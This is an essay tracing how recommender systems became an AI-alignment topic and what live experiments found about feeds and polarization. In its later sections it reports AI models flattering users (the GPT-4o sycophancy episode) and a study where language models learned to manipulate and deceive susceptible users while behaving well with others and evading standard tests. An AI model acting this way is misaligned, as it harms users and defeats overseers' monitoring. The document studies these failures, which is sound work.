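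Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it. A short-sighted recommender does not account for how today's choice affects tomorrow's users, so its incentive to change them is real but hidden. The researchers wanted to know what would reveal such incentives.

In their simplest test, a program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so guessing 0 for both gives the lowest expected error in any one round. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but soon eliminates the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

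Programs trained in the ordinary way predicted as accurately as they could. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once, regularly overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict less accurately at first to make later predictions easier. The researchers had not changed the measure of success, but copies that happened to do this were ahead when training compared them, so they survived.

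Setting γ to zero did not reliably prevent this either. In another test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned a higher reward in the current round, so a program that maximizes only immediate reward should always defect. But in three runs out of five, programs trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, even without population training.

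Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic, and that readers come back more or less often depending on how much they like the top story. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster. The readership typically ended up as a single type of person. Population-based training increased the recommender's influence only when the recommender was right more than 60 percent of the time. Less accurate recommenders shifted their readers less than ordinarily trained ones of the same accuracy. The simulation shows that a new training method can increase a recommender's influence while its objective stays the same. It is not evidence that news sites change people, because the researchers built that influence into the simulation.

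Web companies' A/B tests, which often run for weeks, resemble population-based training in which engineers select the winners. A version of a ranker has an advantage if it makes its own group of users easier to please. Long-run metrics such as Bing's sessions per user plausibly add to this, since they also reward a version that creates a habit.

The proposed remedy moved each copy to a different environment every round, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. A company that moved users between versions every day would also be unable to measure slow effects like ads blindness.

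Krueger and colleagues cited Omohundro and Bostrom alongside Pariser and work on Yahoo's bandit algorithm for recommending news. Ten years earlier, the two groups of writers had hardly mentioned each other.

### Simulated users with changing tastes

Russell and three co-authors modelled the tastes themselves. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, described a user's tastes at time t by a list of numbers u and an item by a list x. Engagement is u · x, the same multiplication that Netflix Prize teams used to predict ratings. The user picks an item from those on offer, and u then changes in a way that depends on what the recommender offered. A far-sighted recommender maximizes

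u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + u₃ · x₃ + …

A recommender that maximizes total engagement can do so by finding better items for the user's present tastes or by shifting those tastes toward ones that produce more engagement. Some tastes are easier to serve, for instance because there is more material for them or because people who hold them react more strongly. The objective places no value on leaving tastes unchanged, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

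The simulation represented tastes as directions on a circle, and nearly all users started close to 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs. The last two columns show the value of the same items, one by users' initial tastes and the other by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

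| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less. For the bottom row, Carroll and colleagues added the last two columns to the objective to penalize the recommender for causing unusual changes. This reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

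A company cannot look up its users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of past choices to estimate tastes and predict how they would change under a new recommender. They then trained recommenders entirely on this model. Judged by the simulated users' real tastes, the recommender trained with the penalty had a total of 15.52 across three scores, compared with 3.36 for the one trained without it. In principle, a company could use its own logs in the same way to check a recommender before launching it.

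Carroll and colleagues wrote that they had chosen conditions in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings might differ. They added that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their method penalizes any unusual change in preferences, including the opera lover's.

### A proof that most machine learning is safe

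Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argued that most learning systems in use do not have an alignment problem in any useful sense. They called misalignment strategic if the learner changes the world as part of optimizing its objective, and agnostic if the harm arises later as a side effect. They classed binge viewing as agnostic because Netflix's program had only learned what viewers liked and the habit emerged after its launch, much as climate change followed from cars and cattle. If alignment covers every unforeseen consequence, they argued, then all technology is misaligned and the term is meaningless.

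Their proof concerns learning from data, which includes ordinary click prediction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Examples (x, y), such as a user and that user's response, come from a fixed distribution D.
2. The learner chooses a function h that turns x into a prediction.
3. A different h gives different predictions but does not change D.
4. A verifier, who judges whether things are going well for people, looks only at (x, y).
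5. If the verifier was satisfied before, it will therefore be satisfied with any h.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a feed violates the third one because its examples come from people who have been using the feed. Today's h determines what they see. That determines which clicks go into tomorrow's data and, over time, what people like and who still uses the feed. The distribution at time t + 1 therefore depends on both the distribution and the function at time t. In the two-day example, one recommendation raised the probability of a click from 0.4 to 0.8.

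Under the fourth assumption, the verifier never checks the recommendations, which are what most people would object to. It would accept a ranker that sent everyone lurid clips as long as the training data had looked fine.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could answer that each training run uses a fixed batch of old data, and that any misalignment that follows is agnostic by definition. This is fair for a click predictor that a company trains once, since the program has no way to look for changes in users that would help it. The answer is weaker when the company retrains the program constantly and chooses which versions to keep by their results over weeks, because selection can then favour versions that influence users even if no single version was seeking to. Calling the result "safe" is also too generous, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that agnostic misalignment could be catastrophic.

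They were much stricter about reinforcement learning in the real world, which they called "not safe". They imagined a chatbot whose makers reward it for making people happy. It might find that less intelligent people are happier and gradually make its users less intelligent, and a generation could pass before anyone noticed. The YouTube system doesn't fit neatly into their scheme because it learned from logs of past behaviour, like a click predictor, but used those logs to increase later rewards.

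### Recommenders as a cause

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* urged effective altruists, who try to work out where their time and money will do the most good, to work on recommenders. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, as many hours as 100 million people live through in a day. If better recommendations made those hours 1 percent better, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years a year, each equivalent to a year of life in full health. They said the true gain could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

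Their main argument was that work on recommenders would help align AGI. To serve its users well, a recommender would have to resist manipulation by spammers and governments, learn values from limited feedback, and explain its decisions. They thought an aligned AGI would need to do the same. Researchers could also test ideas on recommenders' millions of users, which was close to the laboratory Karnofsky had wanted in 2013.

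They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 percent of the AGI problem. They also used two estimates from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, which put the whole AGI problem at 3 billion QALYs a year and the reduction in risk from doubling the effort on it at 1 percent. Together, these figures imply that aligning recommenders would contribute 0.01 to 0.1 percent, or 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly the same as the direct benefit.

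Vendrov and Nixon estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on aligning recommenders, and that 10 to 30 researchers could bring about aligned recommenders three years sooner. They put the chance that their model was badly wrong at about 30 percent, and Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the final scores were meaningful. They also warned that the work could backfire, because a company able to reduce anger in a feed could also increase it, and because people who trust a well-behaved recommender might trust a more powerful AI too easily.

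Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, checked the four links the post gave as evidence that recommenders were doing harm. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignored on principle. One led to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the other to a paper on phones and mental capacity that could equally have been about email. Shah was undecided on whether recommenders were a major problem, and had seen specific arguments against the claim that they radicalize people.

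Shah thought that without a definite problem to fix, nobody could be confident that a given change would help. A company that trained its recommender on what people say they value on reflection might have too few such judgments, and the recommender could then go badly wrong on cases they don't cover. People might also say they value none of their idle fun, then find the product too dull to use. If users could ask for content in plain language, they might ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible, which would increase polarization. Shah thought altruists had an advantage over the companies' own staff only where a company's incentives differed from the public good. Shah also thought that anyone mainly concerned about AGI should work on whatever helped most with that, and did not expect it to be recommenders.

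One of the post's authors agreed that the evidence of harm was weak, and on 18 October 2021 added a note to the post saying so. They maintained that their main argument did not depend on that evidence, which is true of the argument from AGI. The argument from direct benefit requires only the modest assumption that recommendations could be 1 percent better, but Shah's doubt about whether a change would be an improvement applies there too.

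The author also argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, still a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions. But Shah thought most systems trained this way just repeated what had worked before, with possible exceptions like the Go program AlphaZero. Repeating what worked is enough for the two-day example, provided the program credits the early clip with the later clicks.

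Another commenter thought research was irrelevant because the algorithms already did what their makers wanted, which was to maximize engagement. On this view, the remedy is political. Hibbard had made a similar argument about corporate AI in 2003.

### How would anyone measure it?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to the idea of an aligned recommender with "I genuinely don't know what this means." People preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in a basic sense the system was already aligned. Beyond that, the engineer could not see how to measure alignment, or how to recognize progress without a measure. Few users rated anything, and users said they liked uplifting documentaries but watched crime shows. If recommending what people said they wanted made more of them cancel, it was unclear whether the company had served them better or worse. The engineer added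 that Netflix earned money from subscriptions and not from viewing time, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people spend money on what they want, an argument that does not apply to feeds funded by ads.

Another user had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, and so doubted even the basic claim. This user proposed a minimal test of whether people are better off because the recommender exists.

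Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a case where the answer is known. Each day a program picks one video out of 1,000. Let a be the squared distance between the video and what the user enjoys, and b the squared distance between its tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this user. Then

chance of watching to the end = e^(−a − b)

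value to the user = 10 − 100a,

where zero is the value of doing something else. Take a documentary with a = 0.05 and b = 0.6. The user finishes it 52 percent of the time, and it is worth 5. A drama full of cliffhangers with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 has a 78 percent chance and is worth −10, so a program that wants finished videos picks the drama. In the full simulation, a program that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77 percent of videos, at an average value of about −2.4. One that always chose what users would most enjoy managed 46 percent, at about +3.

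Real logs record which videos people finished, but not why they finished them. Gorman and Armstrong cite a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their irrationality. Somebody who watches five episodes in a row may love the series or may be bad at stopping, and more viewing data of the same kind will not settle which. Any measure of alignment therefore needs an added assumption, for example that what people think the next morning counts for more than what they did at the time. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, the two best-known institutes studying the risks of superintelligence, and by 2022 he was using a video recommender as a model of the alignment problem.

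*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) named the problem and modelled it in a simulated society of cooperators and cheats. The recommender suggests new contacts, and engagement is the number of times people replace one contact with another. Suggesting cheats produces the most engagement, because people who meet cheats keep looking for someone better. Bing's queries had risen for a similar reason when a bug ruined its results. Recommenders that learned to maximize engagement usually left the society worse off than aligned ones did.

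In *What Are You Optimizing For? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values* (2021), Jonathan Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and two others described how companies had changed live recommenders to promote values such as diversity, well-being and accuracy. Companies usually had people label examples, trained a program to recognize the quality in question, and adjusted the ranking to match. Stray and colleagues found that this had worked for a range of problems, but that companies took them on one at a time and seldom involved users. The researchers wanted better measures of alignment, a say for users in how recommenders are designed and run, and systems that learn by asking people what they value or from judgments people make after time to think. Shah had warned about relying on such considered judgments, and only trials with real users could test that warning.

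## What measurements of live systems found, 2018–2026

Simulations could not show how much real recommenders change their users. Leaked documents, field experiments and court cases have since supplied part of the answer. Most measured effects are small, and most of the careful experiments are about American politics.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to talk more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming professional content, which research suggested was bad for their mental health. The change was an attempt to replace a poor proxy with a better one. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained internal documents, reported that the new measure gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment,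 and adjusted these points for how the people involved were connected.

Ignoring those adjustments, a holiday photo with 200 likes scores 200. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments scores 20 + 50 + 300 = 370. The formula gives long comments the same weight whether people are quarrelling or having a good conversation.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* gives the example of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say, which got tens of thousands of comments and shares, while the site's posts on news, self-care and animals got fewer. In April 2019 European parties complained that the 2018 algorithm change was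 pushing them towards provocative posts and extreme positions. According to CBS News, a Polish party said its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative.

The memos are good evidence that Facebook's staff thought the change had backfired. Mark Zuckerberg rejected their proposed fixes because they would reduce engagement, according to the media writer Mathew Ingram's summary of the Journal's report. The memos are weaker evidence about the change's effect on politics. A party that wants to attack its opponents has a reason to blame Facebook, and nobody could compare Poland under the new ranking with Poland under the old one over the same period. Facebook replied that partisan divisions were older than its feed. Outside researchers found that posts by Republican groups gained more than those by Democratic groups after the change, but they could not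 explain why without seeing the algorithm, as Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

### Turning the algorithm off

Around the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) and a team of outside academics altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Some kept the usual ranking, and others saw the newest posts first.

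The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw and did. On Facebook, time spent fell by 21 percent (Eckles, 2023, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*). The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). But Guess and colleagues found no detectable change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, did not detect a change either.

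The algorithm also did some good. In one version of the analysis, people with the chronological feed knew slightly less about the news, by 0.035 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 to 0.2 SD is already a small effect.)

The comparison was flawed because Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, some of them to slow false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that these measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The political scientist Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to evaluate it independently, called the studies rigorous but said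 Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

"No detectable change" also does not rule out an effect. Cunningham (2023) pointed out that the Facebook experiments could exclude only effects larger than about 0.03 SD. That is small compared with the growth in American affective polarization, about 1.1 SD over forty years, but each experiment changed only one person's feed, not their friends' feeds, and people answered the key survey after about six weeks on average. Cunningham summarized the treatments as roughly a 15 percent cut in one user's exposure to political content on Facebook. If effects are proportional, removing all of it would have nearly seven times the effect (1 / 0.15), which could be as much as 0.2 SD, before counting years of exposure or the influence of friends. Cunningham roughly guessed that social media's total effect was 10 or 20 times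 what such experiments would measure.

Cunningham nevertheless doubted that social media was the main cause of polarization. Polarization had been rising for about twenty years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries have seen no similar increase. Americans also get a lot of partisan news from cable television and talk radio.

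### Turning it on

Everyone in the Facebook experiment had already used the ranked feed, often for years. If the ranking had changed them, three months without it might not reverse the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and of switching it off on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

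Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, as on Facebook. Switching it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their affective polarization did not detectably change.

The likely mechanism is a feedback loop. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists and far fewer by news organizations. Some users then followed the activists, whose posts would then appear in their feeds even without the ranking. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not been switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore removes only part of its influence.

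The result for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had earlier chosen to avoid it, so they may react differently from most users. The effect also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats were largely unaffected. The study covered only X in 2023, and the preferences of the platform's owner may have shaped the ranking.

The conservative shift shows that a deployed ranker can change what its users think, which Carroll and colleagues could only simulate in 2022. A shift in either political direction is not in itself a harm.

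### What users said they wanted

Carroll and Dragan also helped measure whether a live feed gave people what they valued. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users that February. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

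Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and left readers feeling worse about the other party, by 0.17 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preference conflicted. This is direct evidence of the gap that Pariser had described in 2011.

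Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets by scoring each one 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But it achieved this mostly by dropping tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore produce something close to Sunstein's "Daily Me". (With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the method could not look for civil posts from opponents, which users might have welcomed.)

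The audit measured each user at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. How someone feels just after reading a tweet is also weak evidence of how they will feel next month.

### Moving particular posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Later experiments moved only certain posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts expressing at least four made up about a tenth of the average feed.

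Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension to reorder their feeds for the last seven days. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers likened the size of each change to about three years of the national trend. The estimates are imprecise, since the warming could plausibly be as low as 0.15 degrees or as high as 4. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. Engagement did not detectably change. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted.

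Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

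Averaged over all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about two and a half years' worth of the national increase. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues concluded that a ranking can be better for society without always reducing engagement. But users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, so a feed that makes people less hostile may also please them less. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence.

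The findings are somewhat uncertain because the team tested ten main outcomes, all registered in advance. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Many participants also skipped the last survey, which drew 3,739 responses. A fluke is less likely because the earlier result from Piccardi and colleagues was in the same direction.

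| Study | Platform and sample | What changed | Feelings about the parties | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, about 44,000 | Ranking off for 3 months | No detectable change | 21% less time on Facebook |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 4,965 | Ranking on or off for 7 weeks | No detectable change | Views 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on |
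| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 806 | Ranked tweets compared with newest | 0.17 SD worse about the other party, just after reading | Political tweets rated 0.18 SD lower |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1,256 | Hostile posts moved up or down for 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | No detectable change in engagement |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 9,386 | Five new rankings for up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly worse user experience |

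These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 experiments were too imprecise to detect an effect of about the size that Stray and colleagues found, a reduction of 0.027 SD. The studies also measured different outcomes. People form their feelings about a party over a lifetime, while their opinion on a recent criminal investigation may rest on a few weeks of news.

None of the experiments measured how people who write posts adapt to the ranking, as they did at Facebook in 2018. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but a score for "compassion" is also a proxy, and writers could learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

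### Well-being and the courts

As part of the 2020 project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues also measured mood. They paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts for the six weeks before the election, and compared them with people who deactivated for only the first of those weeks (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. Deactivation removes friends' messages and everything else along with the ranking, so the algorithm accounts for only part of this small improvement, if any. The average could also hide serious harm to a few people.

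On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming one such person, a 20-year-old woman with mental health problems (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta, and found that both companies had acted with malice, the Daily Journal reported. Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million.

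The verdict matters partly because it was the first from a group of lawsuits with more than 1,600 plaintiffs (LegalReader, *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction*, 2026). But it is limited evidence about recommender systems. The jurors had to decide what was more likely than not in one woman's case, and they split 10 to 2 on questions of negligence; California requires nine votes. They did not have to estimate how many other users had suffered, or separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or endless scrolling. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

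A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a lawsuit about child sexual exploitation. That case is even less informative about ranking, because the jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms (Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026)).

European regulators addressed the recommender more directly. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommender system. A preliminary finding sets out the regulator's case before the company has fully answered it. The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can find a breach without proving that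 the feed harmed any particular person.

### The same proxy in chatbots

Chatbots that learn from their users' approval can go wrong in much the same way as feeds. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

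Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Say an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50 percent chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one scores 0.6 and has an 80 percent chance. If the thumbs get weight w and the main signal gets the rest, the totals are

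honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.4. Below that, the thumbs don't change which answer wins, so a developer who raises the weight gradually may see no problem until it crosses that threshold.

OpenAI's checks resembled the ones that had nearly misled Bing's engineers in 2012. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test. It later called this the wrong decision. It did not publish an estimate of how many people the update had harmed. Users noticed the flattery and complained publicly within days, probably because it was easier to notice than a gradual change in a news feed.

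Manipulation that affects only a few users would be harder to spot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in tasks that included therapy-style conversations, booking help and political questions. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

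Some invented numbers show why an average would miss this. Suppose that all users approve of 70 percent of honest answers. Most approve of only 20 percent of manipulative ones, but the susceptible 2 percent approve of 95 percent. The approval rates are:

honest with everyone: 70 percent

manipulative with everyone: 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 95 = 21.5 percent

manipulative only with the susceptible: 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 95 = 70.5 percent

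Training therefore favours the third policy, and a company that watched the average would see a slight improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but how often it happens to real people is unknown. Carroll had modelled the same incentive two years earlier in a recommender, which has to choose from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write something new for each person.

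## Which explanations of the lag fit the record

The best-supported explanation of the lag is that early safety writers worried about self-improving agents and deliberately left other software out. This fits the Singularity Institute but doesn't explain why people who doubted that such agents were coming, such as most of the 2009 AAAI panel, also overlooked systems that maximize clicks at their users' expense. The most likely reason is that the harms were slow, thinly spread and hard to measure.

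Safety researchers began to mention feeds in 2015 and were discussing recommenders at length by 2019. If a proposed cause of the lag was still present in 2019, it may have delayed this discussion, but it cannot have been enough by itself to prevent it.

| Proposed cause | Had it gone by 2019? |
|---|---|
| People did not call working systems AI | Yes, companies and newspapers were calling machine learning AI again |
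| Safety writers considered only self-improving agents | Largely |
| Their theory left out systems without explicit goals | Largely |
| The two groups shared few people, venues or data | Partly, since some machine learning researchers had taken up safety |
| Companies kept their systems secret and profited from them | No |
| The harms were diffuse and hard to measure | No, the large feed experiments came out from 2023 |
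| Other people seemed to be handling the harms | No, there were more such people than before |

### What people called AI

The label was probably not the main cause of the lag, because safety writers did recognize search and advertising software as AI. Yudkowsky called data-mining systems "tool-level AIs" in 2001, and Bostrom called Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built.

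The label may have had more influence on who entered the field. David Krueger, who later led the research on hidden incentives in recommenders, describes his path in his 2026 memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. He started college in 2007 and was excited to hear about machine learning halfway through his degree, but it turned out to be "glorified statistics". He concluded that nobody had any idea how to build what he calls Real AI. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, which persuaded him that Real AI might be a couple of decades away rather than a century. In one afternoon he went from not knowing what to study to knowing he had to join a deep learning group.

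Before that, Krueger had imagined a society run by cheap algorithms that didn't really understand anything. They would decide who got a job or a place at a good school, which products people could buy, and whether anyone listened to their ideas. This fairly describes ranking systems, so he had thought of the harm. But it was the prospect of human-level AI that made him take up AI research. His story therefore suggests a judgement about what mattered most, more than confusion about a word. However, it is one person's memory, written over a decade later with knowledge of what happened next.

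### The threat model and the theory

If the threat model caused the lag, we would expect safety writers to have considered ordinary software and dismissed it because it could not improve itself. Yudkowsky did this in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and again in his answer to Hibbard in 2003. Such direct evidence is unusual because people seldom write down what they have decided not to study.

The threat model also changed at about the right time to help explain the lag. Burden et al. divide the field's history into three periods: speculation before 2000, an era of decision theory that ended with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the era of deep learning. In their summary, the main argument of the middle period was that progress would come in a sudden jump and produce a general, goal-directed superintelligence. Almost any goal would lead such a machine to seize resources, so the result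 would be a catastrophe unless its builders were very careful.

After 2014, safety researchers questioned most of this. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that slightly worse versions usually come before any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. If so, existing systems are early versions of the dangerous ones and worth studying. Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many services that each perform a limited task, in which case a video recommender is a modest example of advanced AI.

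Burden et al. think the case for serious risk still holds despite these criticisms, partly because researchers have described disasters that don't require a sudden jump. In one, companies and governments train many systems on targets such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction, and people gradually lose control as the systems get better at hitting the targets. This is the problem of proxy objectives at a very large scale, and a click-maximizing feed fits into it more easily than it fits into a story about a machine that rewrites its own code.

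But Burden et al. credit the change to deep learning, and the successes they list are image recognition, Atari games, Go, Dota 2 and protein folding. Web ranking, arguably the most profitable use of machine learning at the time, is not on the list. Safety researchers seem to have reached recommenders indirectly, after game-playing programs convinced them that the dangerous systems would be learned ones.

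The word "alignment" followed a similar route. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace its earliest uses, from about 2014, to work on highly advanced future AI. Other researchers then adopted it, and it now has at least three meanings. Take a feed that gets more clicks by showing angry political clips:

- It is aligned if alignment means doing what its developers intended, since they asked for clicks.
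- It is misaligned if alignment means not making bad social trends worse.
- If alignment means not optimizing for undesirable effects in the world, the answer depends on the feed. A simple click predictor would probably pass, and a far-sighted recommender might not.

Jha and his co-authors argue that these aims can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object to this without other safeguards, because it makes the models more capable. The paper attributes many disputes about alignment to disagreement about which threat matters. That description also fits Hibbard's exchange with Yudkowsky well.

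A related explanation is that the theory had no place for a system without explicit goals, but the gap in the theory looks more like a result of where people's attention was than a cause of it. Early writers were already able to describe how a learned system goes wrong, as Yudkowsky did with the tank classifier and the bank's neural network. Russell's 2019 argument that a recommender can profit by making its users more predictable needs only the expected-value formula that safety writers were already using in 2001. Russell added a user who changes in response to the system, which took no new mathematics.

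### Separate people and separate papers

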